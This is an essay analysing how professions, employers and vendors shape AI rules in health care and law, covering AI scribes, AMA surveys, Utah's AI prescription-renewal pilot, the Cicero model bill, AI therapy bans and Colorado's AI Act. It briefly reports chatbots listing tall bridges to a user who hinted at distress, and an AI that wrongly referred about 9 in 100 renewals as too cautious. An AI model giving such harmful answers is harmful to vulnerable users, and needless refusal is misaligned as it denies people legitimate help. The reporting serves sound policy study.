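Estimates of how many errors checking catches vary widely. *For the record*, a review of AI documentation in dentistry and wider healthcare, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A catch rate of nearly 90% would make the rule in the example worthwhile. But speech recognition mostly gets words wrong, while AI scribes also leave things out, and omissions are hard to spot, according to the review.

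Doctors did much worse in an experiment that Biro and colleagues published in 2025. Twenty primary care physicians saw AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages, and four of the drafts contained errors, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. The medical reference service epocrates reports that the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unchanged, and that 13 to 15 of the 20 did not deal with the errors adequately. If only a quarter to a third of doctors catch an error, checking in the example saves $2.50 to $3.50 a note but costs $6.

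Two minutes may also be too short. Clinicians in the simulations that *For the record* covers took 4.5 minutes on average to edit a draft. At $3 a minute, that editing costs $13.50, more than the $10 of harm it could prevent, although the clinicians presumably spent some of the time improving the wording.

AI scribes save doctors a modest amount of time, which a rule requiring them to check each note could cancel out. Rotenstein and colleagues compared 1,809 clinicians who adopted AI scribes with others at the same five US academic centres. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* reports that adopters spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation per eight hours of scheduled patient time. A doctor who sees 16 patients in that time would save a minute per patient. If a rule added two minutes of checking to every note, that doctor would spend more time on notes than without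 the scribe.

*Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation* reports that adopters also fitted in about one more visit every two weeks. The extra visits help waiting patients and bring in money for the clinic, so the benefit doesn't all go to the doctor.

### Reputation, ethics, lawsuits and distrust

The example leaves out several reasons a doctor might want to check a note, and reputation is the easiest to add. A doctor who bears 20% of a $50,000 loss would pay $10,000. If the same error also cost the doctor $20,000 in lost referrals, the expected loss would rise from $2 to $6 a note, and checking would pay for itself. The doctor would lose those referrals only if somebody traced the harm to the note, which is difficult for a patient who can't get the recording.

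Many doctors also think checking is part of the job. *Exploring the Potential of Ambient AI for Inpatient Documentation* reports interviews with junior doctors who had seen AI-written notes of simulated ward rounds. One said, "You need to go back and review everything before it can be used." A doctor who believes this will check whether or not it seems worth the effort, and might welcome a rule that made colleagues do the same. A sense of duty gets a doctor to read the draft, but it may not help them find the error. In Biro's experiment, 75% of the physicians thought the AI drafts were safe.

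Fear of lawsuits can lead doctors to check AI-written notes more carefully or to ask legislators for less liability. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* reports that an AI scribe replaced the name of a stomach drug with the Dutch word for plant care and put advice to continue chemotherapy in a heart patient's note. The paper points out that clinicians remain fully responsible for whatever they sign. In the example, a doctor who gains $2 a note by checking would lose $4 a note by doing so if a law cut the doctor's share of the loss from 80% to 20%.

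Clinicians also turn down many of the tools they are offered, which seems inconsistent with putting convenience first. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 clinicians at a large New York health system used only 19.4% of the replies that AI drafted for them. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, nine of 40 consultants and 11 of 23 trainees used the scribe they were given.

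Distrust may explain the low use, but so may inconvenience. The New York system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered, so clinicians had more to read. A Dartmouth team that analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors found that AI drafts often needed editing, according to Patient Care Online (2026). Low use is therefore poor evidence against the convenience view, because professionals who put convenience first would also ignore a tool that wastes their time.

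### What physicians told the AMA

The AMA surveyed 1,692 US physicians in January and February 2026 for its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*. About 72% used AI for at least one task in their practice, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. In its press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026), the AMA compared the 38% with the 81% figure that includes unsure physicians. The most common use was summarising research and standards of care (39%), while 17% used AI to help with diagnosis.

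The AMA also asked physicians to rank seven regulatory actions by how much each would increase their trust in AI and their likelihood of adopting it. The right-hand column below is an interpretation of who would bear each duty and is not part of the survey.

| Regulatory action | Average rank (1 = most important) | Who would mainly bear it |
|---|---|---|
| Clear liability frameworks | 3.0 | Depends on the framework |
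| Monitoring after release, with error reports and audits | 3.4 | Vendors |
| More oversight of AI medical devices | 3.6 | Vendors |
| More oversight of AI tools that are not devices | 4.1 | Vendors |
| More rules on insurers' use of AI | 4.4 | Insurers |
| More rules on patient consent | 4.7 | Physicians |
| More rules on telling patients about AI | 4.8 | Physicians |

Physicians ranked the two duties on their own practice last, as the convenience view would predict, but the wording of the question could also explain this. Telling patients about a tool doesn't make it more accurate, so a doctor who strongly believes in disclosure could still rank it last as a reason to trust AI. The high ranks for monitoring and device oversight are also hard to explain by convenience alone, because both could delay tools that doctors want to use.

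The top answer, "clear liability frameworks", could mean that physicians want to know who is responsible or that they want someone else to be responsible. An earlier survey, from 2024, suggests that many want the latter. *How to ease physician concerns about health AI* (Henry, 2025) reports that more than 80% of the physicians surveyed thought it important that they not be held liable for AI models' errors.

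In that survey, 47% put more FDA-style oversight of AI devices first, but the 2024 list had only five actions, and liability was not one of them. Some of the physicians who chose oversight might have chosen liability if the AMA had offered it, so the later preference for liability may not mean that physicians have come to care less about oversight.

### Tools that employers have not approved

People's behavior at work is often better evidence of their priorities than their requests to regulators. Wolters Kluwer, which sells AI and reference software to hospitals, commissioned a survey of 518 US health workers in December 2025, about half of them care providers and half administrators. The company's *Shadow AI* (2026) reports that 17% admitted to having used AI tools at work without approval. About one in ten had used an unapproved tool for direct patient care, according to EMARKETER's *Unapproved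 AI use in hospitals grows as doctors seek faster workflows*. Among providers who had used such tools, 45% gave faster work as their main reason, 26% curiosity or experimentation, and 24% better functions than the approved tools had.

This is the most direct support for the convenience view, since these people broke their employer's rules and their most common reason was speed. But if providers used unapproved tools at the same rate as everyone else in the survey, the 45% represents only about 20 people. Some others probably did not admit to using them. Wolters Kluwer also has a commercial interest in its health division chief executive's conclusion that clinicians should use only purpose-built AI.

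Providers may also have worked around the rules because they had no say in them. Only 9% of providers had helped to write, review or update their organisation's AI policies, compared with nearly a third of administrators, according to BenefitsPRO's *Unsanctioned AI tool usage surges in health care amid staff burnout* (2026). In the AMA's survey, 85% of physicians wanted to be consulted about, or responsible for, the adoption of AI in their practice.

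### From survey answers to lobbying

Interest-group theory is about how hard people will fight for what they want, while surveys mostly measure what they want. Physicians can call something important without giving anything up, and when the AMA listed 21 things that might help them adopt AI, majorities rated all but two important. Ranking is more informative because it forces physicians to choose, but only among the options listed. The AMA's options didn't include a duty to check AI output, so its ranking can't show how physicians would react to the rule in the worked example.

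An association's lobbying may also differ from its members' views. Olson argued that people who join for other benefits will stay even when they disagree with the organisation's politics. On AI, however, the AMA's lobbying and its members' answers look similar. In a May 2025 webinar, *The current and future landscape of health care AI policy*, an AMA official supported disclosure duties for records vendors but was "very concerned" about new liability for physicians whose algorithms discriminate. The webinar took place months before the 2026 survey, so the survey's ranking cannot have caused the AMA's position.

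The AMA also uses surveys to make its case. In the same webinar, one of its lawyers cited a finding that 61% of physicians feared AI was increasing or would increase insurers' refusals to approve care in advance. An association that writes the questions and quotes the answers in its advocacy has some control over what legislators hear about its members.

Lobbyists also have limited time, and AI competes with older disputes for it. When the AMA asked physician organisations about their concerns for state policy in 2026, 89% named scope of practice, which covers what nurses and other non-physicians may do without a doctor.

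## The view that professions use AI rules to protect their own work

The American Medical Association (AMA) was fighting over scope of practice long before AI arrived. Henry's *How the AMA is fighting—and winning—for physicians at the state level* describes its campaign with state medical societies against "scope creep", the AMA's name for laws that let non-physicians provide more kinds of care. On this view, rules against AI doctors, therapists and lawyers extend that campaign to a new competitor. The same professional could ask for light rules on the AI tools they use themselves, for convenience, and heavy rules on AI that patients or clients could use without them, for protection.

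### Licensing and its critics

The economist Milton Friedman set out the classic case against licensing in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962). He distinguished certification, in which the state vouches for people who pass its tests but lets others do the work too, from licensure, which makes it illegal to do the work without a licence. He argued that customers can learn as much from certification as from a licence, and remain free to choose someone cheaper. He applied this argument even to medicine, where he thought licensing left some patients with worse care or none. He also noticed that requests for licensing usually come from members of the occupation rather than their customers.

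His distinction also applies to AI. A law that bars companies from calling a chatbot a nurse works like certification, since people can still use the chatbot, while a law that bars the chatbot from giving medical advice works like licensure.

Morris Kleiner, a labour economist, supplied much of the data. In a 2013 paper, Kleiner and Alan Krueger estimated that 29% of US workers needed a government licence and that they earned about 18% more than comparable workers without one. Higher pay could reflect better work, so a 2016 study by Kleiner and three colleagues is better evidence. In states with tighter limits on what nurse practitioners could do without a physician, a child's routine check-up cost 3% to 16% more, and the researchers found no difference in infant mortality. But check-ups so rarely determine whether a child lives that a modest difference in their quality would barely affect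 infant mortality.

Licensing has sometimes saved lives. Anderson and colleagues (2020) studied US midwifery laws from 1900 to 1940 and found that requiring a licence cut maternal deaths by roughly 7%. Many midwives at the time had little formal training, so even a basic test could keep out dangerous practitioners.

Rebecca Allensworth, a law professor, reported in 2017 that state law reserves a majority of seats on about 85% of licensing boards for working members of the profession. In *The Licensing Racket* (2025), based on years of watching boards at work, she concludes that they are strict with newcomers and lenient with colleagues who hurt people. She would keep licensing for medicine but take control of it away from practitioners. In North Carolina, a board made up mostly of practising dentists told non-dentists to stop selling teeth whitening. The US Supreme Court held in 2015 that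 such a board is immune from antitrust law only if the state actively supervises it.

### Competition over tasks

In *The System of Professions* (1988), the sociologist Andrew Abbott called a profession's control over its tasks jurisdiction, and divided professional work into diagnosing a problem, reasoning about what to do, and treating it. A profession's control of a task is most secure when the task is hard to do without that reasoning. Others can take over a task once it becomes routine, so the profession has a reason to insist that it isn't. The American Medical Association (AMA) warned that "prescription renewals aren't routine checkboxes", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). On Abbott's theory, the AMA would say this whether or not it was true, so the warning alone is poor evidence of whether renewals are routine.

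Professions press their claims in law, in the workplace and before the public. Some disputes end with one group in full control of a task, others with the newcomer working under the older profession or only advising it. The AMA prefers the term "augmented intelligence", which gives software the subordinate role. The AMA reported that its delegates voted in June 2026 to oppose the word "provider" when it includes physicians. The objection is an old one, but the Cicero Institute, a think tank that wants states to license medical AI, would also use the word for a company whose software treats patients.

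Abbott's theory is better at predicting where professions will fight than at showing who is right.

### Accountability

The professions' main answer is that patients and clients often can't judge the service they get, even afterwards. A patient who recovers might have recovered without treatment. Friedman's certification works only if customers can weigh the information it gives them, and a frightened or confused patient may not be able to. Licensing holds a person responsible for the work. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), by the physician Azra Bihorac, makes this argument about AI. The state can examine and discipline a doctor, and ask for the reasons behind a choice. It can fine a licensed AI company or revoke its licence, but software made the decision, so there is no doctor to question about it.

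A company can still be accountable in other ways, such as by carrying insurance and by keeping a copy of the software so that investigators can see why it gave a particular answer. Such a copy is a better record than a doctor's memory of a visit two years ago. The Cicero Institute's model bill would require companies to keep these copies for two years, but it exempts components they cannot access, such as another company's large language model, which could be the component that made the decision.

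Accountability is therefore a good reason to insist that someone answers for an AI error, but it doesn't establish whether that person must be a licensed professional. A rule is more likely to protect the public if there is evidence of the harm it is meant to prevent, and if it would be lifted once AI proved as safe as the professional. How much harm the rule itself causes depends on what happens to people who can't get a professional at all.

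### What the AMA has asked for

*Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (Tyroch, 2026), the March resolution that asked the AMA for model legislation against AI substitutes, also asked for a model law to stop the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling independent licences for AI "providers". Tyroch's reasons included a Utah pilot that lets AI renew prescriptions, the Cicero Institute's bill, and a bill in Congress to let FDA-approved AI prescribe. She named no patient harmed by AI, and neither request makes an exception for a system proven as safe as a physician.

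The AMA's own positions are less absolute. In June its delegates adopted policies that treat AI as an assistive tool, not an autonomous decision-maker, according to the AMA. In October it published a framework for AI that takes on clinical functions, on the principle that AI should earn clinical authority through evidence and keep it through performance. Nonalgorithmic points to a footnote that defines a licence for AI as "authorization for an AI system to operate in a defined clinical capacity", as distinct from a licence to practise medicine. In November the AMA announced a policy that AI cannot be licensed as a physician, and an accompanying release added that nobody should call it a doctor.

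These positions are compatible, because software could one day renew prescriptions on its own under the October framework without becoming a physician under the November policy. It could not get a physician's licence however good its safety record, but patients would lose little as long as the October route was really open. They lose even less when the title of physician is reserved, and the reserved title gives them useful information.

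Older AMA policy, reprinted in Tyroch's resolution, is better evidence for the protection view. It calls for a "qualified human" who can intervene in most medical decisions that involve AI, and defines that person as a licensed physician able to provide the same service without AI. This would exclude a nurse practitioner who may legally provide the service alone. Safety could justify requiring a competent human, but it is hard to see why it would justify excluding someone the law already accepts. The policy also says that medical specialty societies should set the standards for AI in their fields, and that payment for clinical AI should depend partly on whether it matches decision-making "familiar to physicians".

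### Utah's prescription renewals

On January 6, 2026, Utah announced an agreement with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) calls it the first state-approved programme of its kind in the country. Utah's AI office can waive rules for a company for one to three years. The chatbot confirms the patient's identity and existing prescription, asks about their medical history, and either sends a renewal to a pharmacy or passes the patient to a doctor. The programme covers about 190 drugs.

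The medical licensing board learned of the programme from the news. On April 20 it asked the state to suspend the programme, in a letter that 11 of its 14 members signed, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) quotes the board's demand that people with medical backgrounds review all such proposals before they start. The board was claiming jurisdiction as well as warning about safety. The state refused to suspend the programme but later set up a joint working group with the board.

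The board had some grounds for its concern about safety. Its chair, the family physician Alan Smith, pointed out that the list included blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer, and said that patients' conditions had often changed after six months. The programme dropped several drugs over safety concerns, including one for irregular heartbeats. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the only publication on Doctronic's technology was a paper by company scientists, which found that its diagnoses matched those of doctors in 80% of 500 telehealth consultations but did not test renewals.

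The state published the first five months of results in May. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives the percentages, which work out as follows for every 100 requests:

| What the AI did | Requests | What the reviewing physicians thought |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | 72 | The first physician agreed in about 66. A second physician approved most of the rest, leaving about 2 that neither approved |
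| Passed the request to a doctor | 28 | The AI was right to do so in about 19 and too cautious in about 9 |

The second physician's approvals suggest that doctors disagree with one another about renewals, so no AI could agree with all of them. But the reviewers worked for Doctronic, and the state has since begun an independent review.

The state had received no reports of serious safety incidents by the time of the board's letter, although outside testers who tried to trick the system found vulnerabilities, according to News From The States. In the first phase a doctor approves every renewal, so this record reflects the doctors' checks as well as the AI's performance. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) also reports that physicians check the output for only the first 250 patients. If the AI would seriously harm 1.2% of patients when nobody checked it, there would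 still be about a 5% chance (0.988^250) of seeing no such case among 250 patients. Even 250 patients without serious harm would therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 1.2%. In the second phase, reviewers will check a 10% sample.

Adam Meier, Cicero's health policy director, attributes the resistance to economic fears. A practice can lose a fee when a renewal doesn't require a visit, but many renewals arrive as messages that practices aren't paid to answer, so the income at stake may be modest. Meier's explanation also doesn't fit everyone who objected. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group with no medical practice to protect, supported the board's call for suspension. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that two of the state's big health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, joined an expanded version of the experiment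 in October.

The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internists, made an objection that better evidence could answer. It opposed autonomous renewals "unless and until" independent evidence showed them to be safe and effective, and asked researchers to look for missed problems and wrong refusals as well as agreement with doctors. It also wanted "appropriate physician oversight." If that means a doctor must approve each renewal, no evidence would be enough to allow autonomous renewals, but the AI could still renew on its own if doctors only audited samples.

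Suspending the programme would leave some patients worse off. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes 125,000 preventable US deaths a year to people not taking their medicines, and about 30% of that problem to difficulty getting the prescription. His company has a commercial interest in these figures because it sells the renewal service. The programme renews only what a licensed clinician has already prescribed, so it helps people who struggle to get back to a doctor more than people who have never had one.

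### The Cicero Institute's model bill

Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, founded the Cicero Institute. The first version of its model bill, the Cicero Institute's *The AI Medical Services Act* (2026), came out in January and states that nothing in it is intended to protect the economic interests of any health profession. The August version, the Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), works like this:

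1. A company applies to the state's licensing division, which has 30 days to point out anything missing and then 90 days to decide.
2. If the division misses the second deadline, the company automatically gets a provisional licence once its representative swears that it meets the insurance, bonding and safety requirements. This licence lasts up to 90 days or until the division decides.
3. An ordinary provisional licence runs for two years. The state may limit where the AI works, how many patients it sees and which conditions it treats, and may require physicians to check a set number of cases.
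4. The company gets a full licence when the division's director finds that the AI performs at least as well as human benchmarks.

The final step would let an AI practise if it proved as good as a doctor, and the AMA's November policy has no condition of this kind. But much of the evidence would come from patients the AI had already treated. The provisional stage also caps the damages injured patients can recover for non-economic harm such as pain.

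Tightening the rules later would be hard. A new rule that materially restricts AI providers would need written findings of a risk to patients, proof that it was the least restrictive remedy, and the votes of two-thirds (six members) of a nine-member advisory board. The board would have four licensed clinicians, one public member and four experts in fields such as technology and health administration, so the four experts could block a rule that all the clinicians and the public member supported. The governor could remove any member at any time. Cicero presents the two-thirds requirement as protection against capture by the professions, but it would make capture by AI companies easier.

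The main argument for the bill is access to care. Patients could get around the provisional limits on place and numbers if they lived in a shortage area or couldn't see a suitable clinician in time, but they would need a referral or attestation from a licensed physician, which many patients without a doctor would find difficult to get.

Neither state that considered the January version passed it. The Idaho bill appeared on March 25 and went to the House business committee, with no further action (Idaho Legislature, *House Bill 945*, 2026). Idaho's sessions usually end in late March or April, so the bill may have come too late. The free-market Idaho Freedom Foundation also opposed it. Its review, Miller's *House Bill 945* (2026), gave the bill −6, partly because the licences, fees and surety bond of at least $50,000 would make it harder for companies to enter the market. Friedman made a similar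 objection to licensing doctors.

In Iowa, a bill based on the model advanced on March 24 although a group of independent physicians opposed it. A Cicero lobbyist was the only person to speak in favour, according to Iowa Public Radio's *House bill would expand AI use in health care* (2026). BillTrack50's *IA HSB766* (2026) shows no progress beyond committee. The doctors may have stopped the bill, but with so little public support it did not need much opposition to fail. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which circulates model bills to state legislators, still has a draft of the idea posted, the *Clinical AI Services Act*.

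Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania have proposed a federal alternative. In an interview with Penn LDI, the university's health economics institute, Bergman called for an Office of Clinical AI Oversight, funded by developer fees, that would certify autonomous clinical AI against a performance standard. Any system that met the standard could enter the market, and physicians would not vote on their competitors. But because developers would be paying their own regulator, this approach carries a risk of capture too.

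### AI therapy and the title of nurse

Illinois went further than the AMA's policies on autonomous AI. Its August 2025 law bans services from providing therapy through AI, as Axios' *States take the lead policing AI in health care* (2025) reports. Licensed therapists may use AI for administration and, with the client's consent, for supporting tasks such as analysing notes. They may not let it make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapeutic conversations with clients. Fines can reach $10,000 per violation. The state's chapter of the National Association of Social Workers, whose members include many therapists, backed the bill.

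There is real evidence of harm behind the law. Moore and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots on messages that a therapist would find alarming. When a message mentioned losing a job and asked about tall bridges in New York, some chatbots listed them. There is also evidence of benefit from a trial by Heinz and colleagues (2025), which randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to a therapy chatbot called Therabot or to a waiting list. Among users with depression, symptoms of depression fell by 51% on average. But staff monitored the conversations and could step in, and a waiting list is an easy comparison to beat, so the trial doesn't show that the chatbot could work safely alone.

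The Illinois law has no exception for a chatbot that passes such a trial, or even a much better trial. A company could not offer Therabot to the public as therapy, and a therapist could not let it counsel clients. This makes the law the clearest case in health care for the view that professions use AI rules to protect their own work, even though its supporters had real dangers in mind. People who can't afford a therapist can still confide in a general-purpose chatbot that nobody markets as therapy, so the ban may move some of them from products designed for therapy to products that nobody has tested for it.

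Other states have followed. Nevada bars AI from providing direct behavioural health care, according to Avalere Health's *State Oversight of AI in Healthcare*. Pennsylvania's House Bill 1993 is similar to the Illinois law, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026). In California, the professional associations of psychologists and of marriage and family therapists, along with the state's behavioural health association, sponsored SB 903, which regulates AI in psychotherapy. The board's *Bill Analysis* (2026) recommended supporting the bill if its author amended it. Friedman would expect professions to sponsor such a bill, although therapists are also the people most likely to see clients whom a chatbot has harmed.

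Oregon took a milder course with a 2025 law that reserves "registered nurse" and related titles for humans, so companies can't use them for AI agents. Its sponsor, Representative Travis Nelson, is a nurse. By then, companies had begun to advertise AI "nurses", some for about $9 an hour. The harm is that people misunderstand who is advising them, so the legislature didn't need evidence of injuries. The law would remain in force even if AI became as safe as a nurse, but patients would still want to know that the caller was software. Patients lose no service, because the same agent can make the same call under another name. Nurses also benefit commercially, since people trust the title.

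### Chatbots and the practice of law

Every US state restricts who may practise law, and many definitions of legal practice include applying the law to one person's situation. The ban on unauthorised practice applies when there is no lawyer. Lawyers' own use of AI raises different questions, because a lawyer remains responsible for the work.

The company DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", ran into both this ban and consumer protection law. In January 2023 it planned to have AI feed lines to a defendant in traffic court through an earpiece. Its founder, Joshua Browder, dropped the plan and said that state bar officials had threatened him with prosecution. The Federal Trade Commission alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. An order that became final in early 2025 required the company to pay $193,000 and notify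 past subscribers. It also bars the company from advertising that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence. DoNotPay did not admit wrongdoing.

The FTC's order addresses a false claim about the chatbot's performance, and the restriction ends when the company can show that the claim is true. Customers can use the chatbot in the meantime. A bar official who enforces the ban on unauthorised practice against the same product does not have to show that its advice was wrong, and good results are generally no defence.

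A New York bill sponsored by State Senator Kristen Gonzalez would extend the stricter approach to chatbots across the licensed professions. As introduced, it would forbid operators to let a chatbot give substantive advice that would be unlicensed practice if a person gave it, and users could sue for damages. Operators could not escape liability by telling users that they are talking to a machine. Liability depends on harm, but the ban covers good advice as well as bad, so operators would find it safest to refuse every medical or legal question. *To protect consumers, regulate AI chatbots*, an opinion article from Politics at NYU, objects that few people mistake ChatGPT for a doctor, while many doctors and lawyers use AI out of public view. The article proposes instead that professionals be made to explain their use of AI and review what it produces, which would put the burden on the people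 whom the bill protects from competition.

The loss could be larger in law than in medicine. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid, reported in 2022 that low-income Americans got no help or not enough help for 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. Without a chatbot, a tenant facing eviction who has no lawyer may have to guess. But a chatbot that invents a deadline could leave the tenant worse off than a court's own leaflet would.

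Utah and Arizona have tested a more open market for legal services. In 2020 the Utah Supreme Court began to let approved businesses offer them in ways its ordinary rules forbid, such as through software or people who are not lawyers. The businesses report data on whether customers got a wrong legal result, failed to exercise their legal rights, or bought something they didn't need. The court's regulators can tighten or loosen the conditions based on these measures of harm. Rasa, one of the approved companies, uses software to help people clear old criminal records. Arizona ended its ban on non-lawyer ownership of law firms in 2021.

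Leading lawyers helped to design Utah's legal experiment, and a former president of the state bar co-chaired the group that proposed it. This fits poorly with a simple theory of professional self-protection, though the court narrowed the experiment in 2024 by tightening its entry conditions. The number of participants fell from 39 to about a dozen, while the number of licensed firms in Arizona grew to more than 130. Stanford researchers who studied both states found little sign of harm to consumers. But most of the firms still rely on lawyers to do or supervise the legal work, so their record is weak evidence that a chatbot could safely advise people on its own.

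## The view that employers and vendors count for more, and what comment records show

Professional users' motives affect AI rules only if regulators act on their requests. Another view is that employers and vendors have more influence because they have lawyers, lobbyists and regular contact with officials, while most practitioners never write to a regulator. Practitioners' letters may also repeat arguments that an employer or software supplier wrote for them, and their associations may depend on money from the companies whose products the associations comment on.

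Comment records can show how many practitioners write and sometimes who pays them. It is harder to tell when a hospital's argument came from a supplier, because the hospital has no reason to disclose that the supplier asked for the letter. The news channel CNBC published one such request, which the records-software company Epic made in 2020.

### Epic's appeal to hospital chief executives

In 2019 HHS proposed a rule to make it easier for patients to get their records and for rival software systems to exchange them. The rule did not concern AI, but the same HHS office later wrote the AI disclosure rule for records software. Epic opposed the 2019 proposal. In January 2020 its chief executive, Judy Faulkner, emailed the heads of hospital systems that used Epic's software, telling them that "very little time is left" and asking them to sign a letter to HHS alongside the company. Fierce Healthcare's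 *Epic CEO sends letter to hospital customers urging them to speak out* reports Faulkner's warnings that costs would rise, care would suffer and patients would lose control of confidential information.

Hospitals could not easily ignore Epic. It had more than a quarter of the US hospital market for records software, and 58% among hospitals with at least 500 beds. Replacing a records system is slow and expensive, so a hospital has good reason to stay on friendly terms with its supplier.

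Becker's Hospital Review's *The 66 hospitals, health systems that signed Epic's letter opposing interoperability rules* lists NYU Langone Health among the signatories. KFF Health News' *About 60 Hospitals Join Epic In Fight Against HHS Rules* (2020) reports that the health systems feared the rule would be "overly burdensome" and endanger privacy, which are a hospital's own concerns. But the letter also objected to weak protection for the intellectual property of records-software developers and to the timetable for fines, according to OPEN MINDS's *EHR Vendor, Epic & 60 Health Systems Urge HHS*. The intellectual property belongs to companies like Epic. The fines were also mainly a vendor's problem, because the 2016 law behind the rule reserved them for software developers and data networks and left hospitals to face separate penalties.

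Cynthia Fisher, a patient advocate who sat on an HHS advisory committee, called Epic's stated concerns "a smokescreen to protect their interests." Epic's spokeswoman replied that HHS had encouraged the company to get others to share their concerns. The hospitals may well have believed what they signed, since their staff would have had to do much of the work.

The chief executive of Cerner, Epic's main rival, supported the rule, and 30 healthcare groups asked HHS to release it without delay, according to the UCSF Center for Digital Health Innovation's *Reading List*. HHS issued the final rule in March 2020, despite the dozens of users' signatures Epic had gathered within about two weeks. Because institutions signed the letter, it doesn't show what the hospitals' doctors and nurses thought. Many of them would have gained from easier access to records held elsewhere.

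### Deployers and the rewriting of Colorado's AI Act

In Colorado, deployers had stronger reasons of their own to lobby. The state's 2024 AI Act covered AI that helps decide who gets a job, health care, education or housing, and it would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful bias in those decisions. Hospitals and schools make such decisions, so the duties mattered to them.

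The act never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026).

Technology companies had pressed for changes from the start. In December 2024, Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force heard from TechNet, the state technology association and the state chamber of commerce, with consumer advocates on a separate panel. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, asked for at least a delay.

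In May 2025 universities and schools asked for a delay too, complaining that nobody had consulted them and warning that compliance could be costly (The Colorado Sun, 2025). The University of Colorado and seven other institutions or college systems wrote that the law could limit students' ability to "embrace new technology in the classroom". They were useful allies for the industry because they were not selling AI. Attorney General Phil Weiser, who would have had to enforce the act, also told senators about its "unintended and problematic consequences" and recommended a delay if they could not fix them in time (Weiser, 2025, *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318*).

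In a special session in August 2025, Colorado legislators introduced four rival bills, including one that would have repealed the act and another that came close to doing so. More than 100 companies and organisations hired roughly 150 lobbyists, according to an Axios Denver count cited in Business Law Today's *Colorado's AI Act*. Legislators agreed only to move the start date from February to June 2026. *In Delaying Its AI Law, Colorado Shows Tech Lobby's Power* (Oduro, 2025) attributes the delay to business and technology lobbying. Not all deployers took the industry's side, though. In the Colorado General Assembly's record of one hearing on AI legislation, the Colorado Bankers Association was neutral on a bill that NetChoice, a technology trade group, opposed.

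In October 2025 Polis appointed a working group of 19 voting and two non-voting members. Unlike its 26-member predecessor, it had no lawmakers or lobbyists, according to The Gazette (2025). The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* (2026) describes private meetings, often with business and technology groups on one side and civil-rights and labour groups on the other. The Gazette (2026) lists hospitals and schools among the parties to two years of negotiations. In March 2026 the group unanimously backed a proposal that the legislature adopted nearly verbatim, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026).

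The new act drops the duty of reasonable care and several requirements on how organisations govern their AI. In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group unrelated to the software company, objects that many safety and testing requirements are gone. According to The Colorado Sun (2026), the working group's plan would still require deployers to make disclosures to consumers after an adverse outcome, and liability would depend on the part each party played in the error. On its *Artificial Intelligence* page, the Colorado Hospital Association credits the law to "careful stakeholding".

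The lawsuit that xAI brought against the original act may explain how quickly legislators replaced it, and perhaps their large majorities, but not the content of the replacement, because the working group had finished its proposal in March, before xAI sued. According to LawFuel, the Justice Department joined the suit on April 24, a federal magistrate judge froze enforcement three days later, and legislators then quickly passed the replacement by votes of 57 to 6 and 34 to 1.

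The group's unanimous agreement is some evidence against simple capture, because the group included civil-rights and labour organisations. But those organisations were bargaining a few months after legislators had considered repealing the law, so they may have accepted a weaker one to avoid having none.

The lobbying has since moved to the attorney general's draft rules. In October, technology, banking and other business groups asked him to revise them, partly to get more time to comply, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay asked him to make the rules stronger. The January start date still stood in late November (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

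Colorado's experience supports the view that deployers have real influence, which need not depend on vendors. But a hospital's interests differ from its doctors', since requiring hospitals to take reasonable care with AI costs the hospital money and protects the doctors who have to use whatever it buys.

### Who writes to regulators

It is hard to say how many practitioners comment on AI rules, because most researchers do not count them separately. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, studied three government consultations on AI. A US consultation on AI models that anyone can download drew 326 comments, including 241 from individuals, 30 from companies and nine from business associations. Australia published 447 submissions, including 161 from individuals, 106 from companies and 30 from business associations. A doctor who wrote in would probably be counted among the individuals,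 and a private hospital among the companies.

*DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) covers 42.3 million comments that 44 US agencies received on all kinds of subjects between 2016 and 2026. Among those with usable text, about 7.7 million came from individuals, 164,000 from industry and 5,500 from labour unions, or about 30 industry comments for every union comment. This ratio overstates the imbalance, since a union may send one letter on behalf of a hundred thousand members.

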